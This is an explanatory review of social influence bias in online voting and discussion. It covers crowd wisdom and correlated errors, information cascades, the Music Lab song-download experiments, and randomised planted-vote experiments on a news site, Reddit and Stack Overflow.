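# Social influence bias in online discussion and voting: how early and loud contributions sway group judgement

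## Why the order and volume of contributions matter to a group's judgement

Social influence bias is a change in people's ratings or judgements that comes from seeing those of others, apart from the quality of the thing judged. For example, a reader might upvote a comment partly because forty people already have. This bias matters because websites now leave many judgements to groups. Forum members vote answers up and down, volunteer editors elect administrators, and teams debate decisions in online chats. In most of these settings, people see what others have said before they contribute, so early contributions can influence later ones.

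Groups can judge or solve problems better than their typical member, an ability called *collective intelligence*. But those who act first or speak most may move the result further than the content of what they say warrants. This raises three separate questions: whether such influence occurs, whether it makes the group's answer less accurate, and whether a particular remedy works. Evidence on one is often mistaken for evidence on another. Influence can do damage even when it leaves the group's accuracy unchanged, because the answers of forty people who copied one another look like forty independent judgements.

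### Why averaging works, and what shared errors do to it

The case for asking many people rests on the *wisdom of crowds*, the accuracy that comes from averaging or counting many independent judgements, whose errors partly cancel. An *independent judgement* is one that a person gives before seeing anyone else's. The best-known example comes from a fair in Plymouth in 1906, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907) analysed 787 of the guesses in *Vox Populi*. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198.

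The ox example makes crowds look somewhat more accurate than they are. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which the average guess missed by 16.5% for the number of candies in a jar, 1.8% for the length of a paper strip and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared real crowds of forecasters with their own members. The crowd beat every member in fewer than 2% of forecasts, and beat most members in fewer than 70%. Artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members practically every time, which suggests that real forecasters err in the same direction more often than members of the textbook crowd do.

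A formula shows how much such leaning costs. Suppose that n people estimate a quantity, that each person's error has the same spread s (its standard deviation), and that any two people's errors correlate to the degree r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The variance of their average is then

s²/n + ((n − 1)/n) · r · s²

The variance of a group's average has two parts. The part due to individual errors shrinks as more people join, while the part due to correlation between those errors rises towards r·s², where r is the correlation and s is the standard deviation of individual errors. For a hundred people with a standard deviation of 20, the average has a standard error of 2 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the variance is 4 + 79.2 = 83.2 and the standard error is about 9.1. With a million people, the standard error would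 still be about 8.9.

Dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)r gives the equivalent number of independent people. Here it is 100/20.8, so the hundred people are worth about five independent ones. Larger crowds lose proportionally more, since five people with the same correlation are already worth 2.8 and the next ninety-five add only two more. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that, in general, a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a more extreme example in which twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together, remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The random noise in their scores still averages out, so the panel's verdicts look steady. An error that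 everybody shares in full, say because this ox looks heavier than it is, remains in the average however large the crowd.

Even with these problems, a group's average judgement is no worse a guide than one member picked at random. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that a simple average is usually better, even when members are biased and their errors correlate. It also found that negatively correlated errors are better than independent ones, so the most useful newcomer is someone whose errors tend to offset everyone else's. Correlated errors reduce how much each extra member adds, but they aren't enough on their own to make a good crowd a bad one.

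People who judge independently can still make similar errors, for example because they have read the same newspapers. Showing them each other's answers correlates their errors further, an effect that Lorenz and colleagues measured in an experiment published in 2011. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) describes how 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, answered factual questions for money, such as the population density of Switzerland. They answered each question five times. On some questions they saw none of the others' answers, on some they saw the average from the previous round, and on some they saw every earlier answer. When students could see the others' answers, their guesses converged and they grew more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The guesses also shifted so that the true value lay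 nearer the edge of their range than the middle.

Mavrodiev and colleagues nonetheless think that influence can help or hurt a crowd, depending on where the group starts. In their model, each person moves towards the group's average while partly keeping their original opinion. This dependence on the starting point is plausible because guesses at large numbers usually include a few very high ones, which pull the average above the typical guess. People who move towards the average therefore mostly move up, which helps a group that began too low but hurts one that began too high. The wider literature is also split. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites studies in which exchanging estimates helped and others in which it produced bias and herding.

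Upvoting and elections count votes instead of averaging numbers. *When the crowd gets it wrong* sets out the corresponding result for votes, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter has the same probability above one half of being right, and the votes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and more than 99.99% of the time in a group of 101.

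Dependence also lowers accuracy here, but the head count from the previous formula does not apply, because the pattern of copying matters as well as the amount. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who sometimes all copy a single opinion and otherwise vote independently. If they copy one time in five, their votes correlate at 0.2, yet a majority vote of 101 people is still right about 94% of the time, compared with 84% for five independent voters.

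### How sensible people copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason perfectly and care only about choosing well can still follow one another into error. This can happen in an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each person sensibly copies those who chose before, so the choices stop revealing what each person privately knows.

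In the simplest version, people choose one at a time between two options. One option is right, and at the start it could be either. Each person has a private signal, such as a hunch or a piece of evidence, that points to the right option with probability p, which is greater than one half. Each person sees all earlier choices but not the signals that led to them. If the evidence is exactly balanced, the person tosses a coin.

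Let p be 0.7. The first person has only their own signal and follows it. The second person can infer the first person's signal from that choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and they choose by coin flip. Both people therefore choose correctly with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. Both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195, and they split with probability 0.21.

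A third person who has seen two matching choices should copy them, even if their own private signal points the other way. Two matching choices are about 3.1 times as likely to be right as wrong (0.595 against 0.195), while a private signal is only about 2.3 times as likely (0.7 against 0.3). Because the third person would copy whatever their signal was, their choice gives the fourth person no new information. The fourth person then copies for the same reason, and so does everyone after. If the first two people split, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as though first in line.

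Splits are unlikely to last. Each further pair of people reduces the chance that no cascade has begun to 21% of its previous value, leaving a chance of 0.04% after ten people. About 75% of sequences eventually settle on the right option and about 25% on the wrong one. Someone in third place who privately disagrees but joins the majority is only 57% confident that the popular choice is right. Someone who does the same in thousandth place, after 999 people have all agreed, is no more confident, because the last 997 choices added no evidence.

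| Chance that one private signal is right | Line settles on the right option | Line settles on the wrong option | Majority of three people answering alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 37% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 25% | 78% |
| 80% | 86% | 14% | 90% |
| 90% | 94% | 6% | 97% |

Late arrivals who watch the line are right only slightly more often than a person alone, 75% of the time instead of 70%. A majority vote among three people who answer separately is right more often than a late arrival, however long the line is.

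If people with balanced evidence trusted their own signal instead of flipping a coin, wrong cascades at p = 0.7 would fall from 25% to about 16%. Similarly, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in their review of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that a second person who is overconfident, and so sticks to a private signal, improves the choices of those who come later.

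Several features of the model carry over to websites. People in the line need to know only the difference between the number of earlier choices for and against, which is what a site displays when it shows a *score*, upvotes minus downvotes. In the model, once one option leads by two, everyone afterwards chooses it. The order of arrival also matters a great deal, since the same four signals can produce opposite outcomes depending on which two come first. If everyone knows that the first person's signal is even slightly better than their own, the second person copies the first, and everyone's choice then depends on one person's evidence. The review mentions an old precaution against this. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from least to most senior.

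The model also differs from online discussion in other ways. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that a wholly decisive first person is often unrealistic, and expect the first person to have disproportionate influence under more general assumptions. A cascade also depends on people seeing choices without reasons. If everyone can see the earlier signals themselves, evidence accumulates and people converge on the right option. A post that gives its grounds passes on something like a signal, while an upvote passes on only a choice, so the model suits vote counts better than argument. Cascades also require coarse choices, because on a continuous scale a small difference in private evidence usually produces a small difference in the answer, which later people can learn from.

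Ordinary pressure to conform should grow stronger as more people join, but a cascade is predicted to stay fragile because it rests on the evidence of a few early people. A modest piece of public news can overturn it even after a great many have joined.

### Lines, crowded rooms and four routes of influence

The cascade model describes a *sequential system*, in which people act one after another and see what came before, as in a forum thread or an upvote count. In a *parallel system*, such as a live chat room, many people speak at the same time in a shared space. Going first should be less of an advantage there than in a sequential system, and talking a lot should be more of one, because a person who writes a third of the messages supplies a third of what everybody reads. The two types overlap, since a chat log also has a first message and dozens of people may be typing into a busy thread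 at once.

*Herding*, or movement toward earlier votes or opinions, can happen in either kind of system and for more than one reason. People may learn from others, taking a high score or a confident answer as evidence, as they do in a cascade. They may also want to conform, and agree with the group because dissent is uncomfortable. *A normative theory of luck* treats both as ways that popular choices come to reflect expressed beliefs that differ from private ones. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart. For example, either could explain why people conformed when they judged the lengths of lines in a group in Asch's experiments of the 1950s.

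A third route is position on the page, which affects votes even when readers have no opinion about the crowd. Readers start at the top and many go no further, so a comment that early votes have moved up gets more votes because more people see it. *Position bias* is the extra attention or votes that an item gets because of its place. The last route is through the argument itself. If the opening post asks whether a new bridge costs too much, the replies will tend to be about cost, and someone who knows that the site floods may never mention it, in which case the votes can't reflect that problem.

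The routes respond to different interventions. Hiding scores should weaken learning and conformity but not the effect of page order, and shuffling the order should do roughly the reverse. Anonymity should make dissent less uncomfortable without making a high score less persuasive. None of these would do much about framing. To reduce that, people would have to write down their own view before reading the thread. A study that finds only that early comments end up ahead doesn't show which route was responsible, or rule out that the early comments were simply better.

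Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation* that comments posted early "have an overweight effect in sequential systems", and that "a small number of strong personalities can overly influence parallel systems". They were introducing a product, a chat system that splits a large group into small rooms linked by AI agents, and three of the four worked for the company that developed it. They support the claim with one experiment, a randomised study of votes on a news site. That study is evidence about early votes, but it does not directly test the effect of early arguments or of talkative people in a chat room. A shift in votes also doesn't show that a group reached a wrong answer, so each part of the claim needs its own test.

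## The Music Lab: the same songs in separate worlds with visible download counts

A hit song may owe its success to its quality or to the people who happened to choose it first, and a sales chart can't show which. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied this by having separate groups choose from the same songs. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs, and 14,341 people took part in two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005. Most were young Americans who came from a website for teenagers.

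The songs had to be unfamiliar so that participants would not already have opinions about them. The researchers drew bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped any that toured widely or already had many listeners. A student-radio DJ and a music editor looked over the final list and recognised nothing on it.

Each visitor saw a menu of band names and song titles. Clicking a title played the song. The visitor then rated it from one to five stars, after which the site offered a free download. Visitors could play as many songs as they liked, but they played fewer than four on average, and at least half played no more than one.

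In each experiment, about 1,400 randomly chosen visitors, a fifth of the total, formed an independent group that could not see anyone else's choices. The others entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. They saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, but nothing from the other worlds. Every count started at zero.

### Why one history cannot show luck

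Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter to explain why several worlds are needed. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. A sceptic might say its success was luck, and a fan might reply that the book had what readers wanted and the publishers missed it. A single history can't settle the argument, because the main evidence for the book's appeal is the success that the appeal is supposed to explain.

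The eight worlds show how the same songs fare with eight similar audiences. A song that does well in all of them probably does so because of its own qualities, but if it tops one chart and ranks low in another, chance must have played a part, since nothing else differed. In these experiments, a song's "quality" means only its popularity in the independent group, where people can't see a chart. Salganik and Watts prefer to call this appeal.

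### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Both measures start from a song's market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in its world. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality within a world. It takes the difference in share between every pair of songs, averages these differences, and divides by twice the average share:

G = average of |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2 × average share)

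Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the shares of two songs. G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. When G is 0.5, the shares of two songs picked at random differ, on average, by the average song's share.

Unpredictability compares worlds with one another. For each song, it is the average difference in share across all 28 pairs of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

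The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ over the 48 songs. Two groups of 700 would differ a little even without influence because they contain different people. To measure this difference, the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

The inequality figures below come from Salganik and Watts. The unpredictability figures come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a 2012 reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues.

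| | First experiment: grid in random order | Second experiment: list, ranked by downloads where counts were visible |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, counts hidden | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality, counts visible | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, counts hidden | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, counts visible | 0.008 | 0.0127 |

Visible counts raised both measures in both experiments. The unpredictability figures look tiny because each song's share of downloads was small. In the second experiment, songs averaged about 21 downloads per world, and a song's total typically differed by about 13 between two worlds.

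### From a grid to a ranked list

In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, so any influence had to come from the download counts and not from a song's position. Visitors had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the second experiment, the site listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The chance of playing the most popular song rose to almost 50%, and the chance of playing one in the middle of the list was about 5%.

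All eight ranked worlds were more unequal than the most unequal grid world. Unpredictability rose by about half, though this increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The female share of the audience also rose, from 36% to 74%, but the researchers doubt this had much effect.

In the ranked list, the songs with the highest download counts also had the top positions, so both could influence listeners. Position has some effect of its own. Krumme and colleagues found that even people in the independent group, who saw the list in random order, were more likely to play songs near the top. Later experiments have tried to separate the two effects. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, cite one in which position had twice the effect of social influence.

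Ranking also gave the earliest visitors more weight. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used the Music Lab data to test whether a song's popularity in a given world was better predicted by its share among the first 30 people there or by its appeal in the independent group. The early share was the better predictor only when the site ranked the songs. They also repeated the design with AI agents that chose from titles and lyrics. For these agents, the early share was the better predictor in all 13 language models tested with ranking, and in 12 of them without it.

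### How far quality limited success

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 newspaper article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing among the five most popular.

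Salganik and Watts also tried to forecast shares in the ranked worlds from shares in the independent group. Their error was only 16% smaller than if they had guessed that every song would do equally well. Luck explains only part of the remaining error. Influence also widens the gap between good and poor songs, and a forecast taken directly from the independent group misses that.

The order of the songs was easier to predict than their shares, and it became more predictable over time. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking with the ranking by quality. Averaged over the eight worlds, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the ranked one. For the later halves, random samples of independent choices had correlations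 with the quality ranking of only 0.79 in the grid experiment and 0.75 in the ranked one, so late choices in the grid worlds followed quality about as closely as uninfluenced choices would. One ranked world moved away from quality, and a song that did not stand out elsewhere beat the song that led in every other world.

Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors missed many of the best songs because they could try only a few of the 48. Later visitors could use the counts to find songs that others had thought worth keeping. This differs from an information cascade, in which people who copy add no new information. A Music Lab visitor who chose a song because it was popular still heard it before deciding whether to download it, so the download added some new information.

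Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts affected only which songs people tried, not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their simulation, in which counts influence listening but not downloading, came close to the real results for the ranked list, with an inequality of 0.52 against 0.51 and an unpredictability of 0.012 against 0.0127. Influence on listening is therefore enough to explain the pattern, but the simulation doesn't rule out a smaller effect on what people thought of a song once they had heard it.

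### Turning the chart upside down

The download counts in these two experiments were accurate. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of false counts in a further experiment with 12,207 people. They let downloads build up, then inverted the chart in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts and places with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Visitors then kept choosing songs, and their downloads updated the chart as usual.

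For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs.

Van de Rijt reads the same experiment more optimistically. A worse option can keep a false lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of the choices so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If 55% of the next, equally large group then choose it, its share falls to 75%. With a lower share, it attracts fewer people in the group after that, and its lead gradually disappears.

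The inverted worlds followed this pattern. The swap put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and its lead then shrank in all 20. Later visitors downloaded the song that had dropped from first place to last more often than the song that replaced it, by 75 to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

Both readings can be true, because a weak song can collect far more downloads than it would on its merits even while its lead is shrinking. The experiment ended during the recovery, so it can't show whether every pair would have returned to its natural order.

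The fall in downloads is the closest the Music Lab comes to showing that influence left people worse off. Visitors who trusted the false counts probably used their few listens on songs they didn't want to keep. True counts did not make people less likely to download the songs they played. In the ranked experiment, people who saw true counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% in the independent group.

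Even accurate counts made the final chart less informative, though. Salganik and Watts ran the ranked version again with 2,930 people who were older and more international, and tested how well a chart from one audience predicted a chart from the other. Compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well, using the other audience's chart reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. The independent group from the other audience was a better predictor. Each visitor gained from seeing what others had chosen, but a record producer using the resulting chart would have learned less about what people liked.

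### From songs to comment threads

Like the ranked experiment, many comment pages show a score beside each item, put the highest scores at the top, and hold more items than most readers will look at. How many of the items people look at seems to matter a good deal. The older audience played about twice as many songs per person as the teenagers had, and its worlds differed less from one another. Epstein and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment that had only ten songs, so everyone could try them all, and found no evidence of social influence. Early votes may therefore affect a thread with ten comments much less than one with five hundred.

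Epstein and colleagues had 549 people vote for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals in 16 separate worlds. Visible votes increased both inequality and unpredictability, as visible download counts had for songs. Pictures are closer to short comments than songs are, since a viewer takes them in at a glance instead of deciding whether to press play. However, the experiment fell short of the 1,000 people the researchers had intended to recruit.

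Forum members write the comments they vote on, whereas Music Lab participants did not make the songs. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 people each pick a small black-and-white image, alter it and add the result to the collection. When participants could see how often others had picked each image, they favoured the popular ones and made more cautious changes. The collections became less varied, and for most of the experiment other people rated the images as less creative. If comments work the same way, early votes could affect what people write next as well as which existing comments succeed.

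The Music Lab also differs from factual discussion because taste has no correct answer. If listeners in one world love "Lockdown" and those in another ignore it, neither group has made a mistake. Epstein and colleagues even count this divergence as a benefit in culture, because it lets unusual local favourites emerge. But forum users do make a mistake when they vote a false answer to the top, and only experiments on questions with correct answers can show how often that happens.

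Music Lab visitors also chose which songs to hear, and they downloaded songs for themselves. In online discussions, readers often see a comment and its score together without choosing to, and voting sends a message to others. The score might then affect their opinion of the comment itself, which researchers have tested by randomising votes on comments. The Music Lab had no equivalent of a downvote, so visitors who thought a song was overrated could only skip it.

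All 48 songs were available from the start. The experiments therefore measured how early listeners' choices influenced later ones, but not the effect of contributing early. In an online discussion, a comment posted in the first minute has more time to collect votes than one posted an hour later.

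## One random vote: experiments on a news site, Reddit and Stack Overflow

Popular comments may keep gaining votes simply because they are good. Researchers can rule this out by adding a vote to randomly chosen comments, so that comments with and without the extra vote are about equally good on average. A lasting gap between their scores must then come from the added vote.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind on a social news site, where users post links, comment on them, and vote the comments up or down. Rosenberg and colleagues cite it for their claim about early comments. The researchers could not name the site, but it worked much like Reddit. The figures below come from Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The experiment covered 101,281 comments between December 2010 and May 2011. The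 researchers gave 4,049 of them an upvote and 1,942 a downvote as soon as they appeared, roughly matching the site's usual mix, and left the other 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments, about three for each.

The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. Upvoted comments also had final scores 25% higher on average. Aral adds in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that they were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more. The average score on the site was 1.9.

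If untouched comments also averaged about 1.9, the 25% rise is roughly half a point per comment. That half point must have come from other users, because the researchers' single upvote on each comment would by itself have raised the average by 53%.

Planted downvotes had little effect on a comment's final score. People who saw one were more likely to downvote the comment too, but even more likely to upvote it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Muchnik and colleagues call the second reaction a *correction effect*, in which people vote against an earlier vote that seems undeserved. People did not correct undeserved upvotes to a comparable degree.

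Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by time, not by score. A planted vote therefore couldn't move a comment up the page, so position bias can't explain the result. In this respect the experiment resembles the Music Lab's randomly ordered grid more than its ranked list.

### More voters or different votes

A score can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three people vote on a comment, two up and one down, for a score of 1. If a planted vote draws attention to the comment and six people vote instead, in the same proportions, the score becomes 2. The score would also rise if the planted vote brought in people who upvote nearly everything. The planted vote has changed people's judgement only if some who would otherwise have voted down now vote up.

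In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains how the researchers tried to tell these possibilities apart. The same users appeared many times in the data, and each could vote up, vote down or abstain. This let the researchers check whether planted votes changed which kinds of people voted, and whether the planted votes changed the share of upvotes among people of the same kind.

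Planted votes increased turnout, which by itself raised scores because most votes on the site were upvotes. The researchers found little evidence that planted votes changed the mix of people who voted. But the share of upvotes within groups of similar users did change, and Taylor concludes that changed opinion was "at least one significant component" of the effect. Aral puts it more strongly, writing that negative raters were becoming positive ones.

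However, the experiment measured opinions by votes, so it can't show whether a high score persuaded people or they upvoted only to fit in.

### Topics and friends

Herding on upvotes varied by topic. According to MIT News, it occurred for politics, culture and society, and business, but not for economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson wondered whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is. That would fit IT and economics, where facts can settle more disputes, but it's harder to see how it would fit "fun". The seven topics averaged fewer than 600 upvoted comments each, so the experiment may have missed small effects in some of them.

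The site let users name others as friends, and Aral reports that friends were quicker to add to a comment's high score and quicker to raise a low one. Some of the correction effect may therefore have reflected loyalty to the author rather than a judgement about the comment. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the difference between the effects of upvotes and downvotes would be easier to explain if people on the site were generally positive, and asked whether the same would happen elsewhere.

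### Two experiments on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger tested this on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with the newest comment on the first post in Reddit's "rising" list. The programs also chose the timing of each vote at random, either immediately or after a delay of between 30 seconds and an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

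| | News site comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number upvoted | 4,049 | 30,998 | 35,704 |
| Number downvoted | 1,942 | 30,796 | 31,830 |
| Number left alone | 95,290 | 31,225 | 28,952 |
| Average final score after an upvote | 25% higher | 11.02% higher | no clear change |
| Average final score after a downvote | no clear change | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |
| What decided the order on the page | time | votes and time | votes, among replies to the same post or comment |

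Upvotes and downvotes both influenced later votes on posts, though not equally. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the post experiment, shows that the typical post received little attention. The median final score was 2, which an upvote left unchanged and a downvote reduced to 1.

Most of the effect was among the more successful posts. An upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Downvotes did not affect the chance of a very high score. Glenski and Weninger conclude that "vote nudging", in which someone asks a few friends to upvote a new post, can work extremely well.

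Comments showed almost the opposite pattern from the news site. An upvote made no clear difference to the average score, while a downvote reduced it by more than a third and made a comment 46.6% less likely to reach a score of 2,000. Any correction effect was too weak to offset the downvote.

### Why the results conflict

Glenski and Weninger's main explanation is the order in which the sites displayed comments. Reddit placed posts and comments with more votes higher up, and by default it showed only the first 200 comments on a post. A downvote could push a new comment out of sight, and readers who didn't see it couldn't correct the vote. On the news site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so readers could still upvote it.

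This could also explain why upvotes did so little for Reddit comments. The program chose comments on posts that were only starting to become popular, so most of the comments were probably already among the first 200. An upvote could then add little visibility, while a downvote could remove a lot. An upvote on a post could bring it many more readers, and more readers usually meant a higher score because Reddit discourages downvoting anything on topic. However, Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position on the page, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

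The two sites also differed in how well people knew each other. On Reddit, more than 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before. If friends did much of the correcting on the news site, downvoted comments on Reddit had few friends to correct their scores.

Timing is a weaker explanation. Muchnik and colleagues always voted immediately, whereas most of the experimental votes on Reddit came later. But immediate downvotes on Reddit also lowered scores, and the delay made little difference for posts. For comments, upvotes stopped having a detectable effect after an hour, and late downvotes had mixed results. Late voting should therefore have weakened the effect of downvotes on Reddit, yet downvotes had a stronger effect there than on the news site.

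The conflict may come partly from how the researchers measured success. A few Reddit comments had enormous scores and most had hardly any votes, which makes averages unreliable. If nine comments score 1 and a tenth scores 500, the average is 50.9. Adding a point to each of the nine raises the average by less than 2%, while lowering only the top score, from 500 to 300, reduces it by 39%.

The Mann-Whitney test avoids this problem by ranking all the scores and comparing the ranks of the two groups, so a huge score counts only as one high rank. On this test, upvoted Reddit comments clearly differed from untouched ones (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), even though their average scores did not. The upvotes probably gave many ordinary comments a small boost without helping the few that dominate the average.

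There is also reason to be careful with the 37.4% figure. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, so each should have had about 32,160, give or take a few hundred. But there were 6,752 more upvoted comments than untouched ones, and Glenski and Weninger don't explain the difference. If comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with their votes, the remaining groups may not have been equally good to begin with. The post results are more trustworthy because the three groups of posts were as close in size as chance would predict.

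Finally, the news site had far fewer downvoted items (1,942), so Muchnik and colleagues could have missed a drop as small as the 5.15% that Glenski and Weninger found for posts. They would have been much less likely to miss a drop of 37.4%.

The effects of votes varied as much across Reddit's communities, or subreddits, as across the news site's topics. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts, upvotes had a significant effect in 22%, downvotes did in 21.6%, and both did in 5.4%. If the two effects were unrelated, about 4.8% would have shown both, so there was little sign of a kind of community that follows both upvotes and downvotes.

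### Whether the inflated comments were worse

Muchnik and colleagues chose comments at random, so the extra half point did not reflect quality. It would lift a comment that deserves a score of 2.0 above one that deserves 2.3, but not above one that deserves 10. To find out how often planted votes put a weaker comment ahead, the researchers would have needed people to judge the comments without seeing any scores. Neither they nor Glenski and Weninger had such judgements, so the experiments can't show whether the inflated comments were worse than those they beat, or whether readers ended up misinformed.

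The untouched comments can't fill this gap, because real early votes influenced their scores in the same way. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, use a mathematical model to work out when this kind of influence distorts ratings permanently. In their model, people rate an item one after another. Each person sees the current average, x, and has their own opinion of the item, r. They give a rating between the two:

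rating = λx + (1 − λ)r

The weight λ is 0 for someone who ignores the average and 1 for someone who simply repeats it. If λ does not depend on the average that people see, then as more people rate the item, the average settles at

μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − average λ)

Here μ is the average rating people would give independently, and Cov(λ, r) is the covariance between weight and opinion. The covariance is positive if people who like the item more also follow the crowd more. If weight and opinion are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so the average returns to μ however strong the influence is, and a few fake early ratings have no lasting effect.

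The average stays too high if critics are easier to sway than fans. Suppose raters mix their own opinion with the current average. Half would give an item 4 out of 10 on their own and give the average a weight of 0.6, while the other half would give it 8 and use a weight of 0.2. Independent ratings would average 6, but with influence the average settles at about 6.7, because the critics move up more than the fans move down. Aral's account of the news site, where negative raters turned positive and people resisted low scores, resembles this case. If he is right, scores there were inflated even when nobody planted a vote.

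In these examples the first raters don't affect where the average ends up. They can matter if the weight people give the average also depends on how far it is from their own opinion. Kontalexi and colleagues show that there is still only one possible outcome if people give an average less weight the further it is from their own view. Without that condition, an item that divides opinion can have two stable averages, far apart, and a few early raters can decide which one it reaches.

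The model describes averages over a very large number of ratings, whereas a comment's score is a running total, so an early surplus of votes stays in it instead of being diluted. The comments on the news site also received only about three votes each, which left little chance for later votes to correct a score, even if they would have done so eventually.

Aral suspects that influence also helps to explain why five-star reviews are so common on sites such as Amazon. He points to a small study in which 66 students rated a music CD without seeing earlier ratings. Their scores clustered in the middle, whereas most Amazon ratings for the same CD were five stars. The researchers attributed the difference to people mostly buying, and then reviewing, things they already expect to like. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison can't separate them.

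### What an upvote does to the person who receives it

Votes can also affect how much people contribute after receiving them. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) studied this on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Between June and October 2022, they gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and tracked what the askers did next. The final sample contained 22,856 questions, each from a different person.

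Within four weeks, 28.8% of the people who received upvotes had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of those who did not, a relative increase of 6.3%. The upvotes also raised the share who answered someone else's question from 16.3% to 18.4%, a relative increase of 12.9%. After twelve weeks the effect on asking had disappeared, but people who had received upvotes were still 6.4% more likely to have answered a question.

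A second upvote had no measurable additional effect. But the trial was too small to test this well, because it had at most a 30% chance of detecting differences as small as those between the groups with one and two upvotes.

Unlike the news site, Stack Overflow showed no sign of herding. Apart from the planted votes, upvoted questions gained no more votes than the others. But questions attracted very few votes, and the average untouched question gained only 0.07 points over the four weeks. A 25% rise would have been less than 0.02 points, too little for the trial to detect reliably.

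The planted upvotes made questions more visible, because Stack Overflow uses votes to rank them. For questions with no answer at the start, an upvote increased the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. The asker might then have become more active because of the answer rather than the upvote itself.

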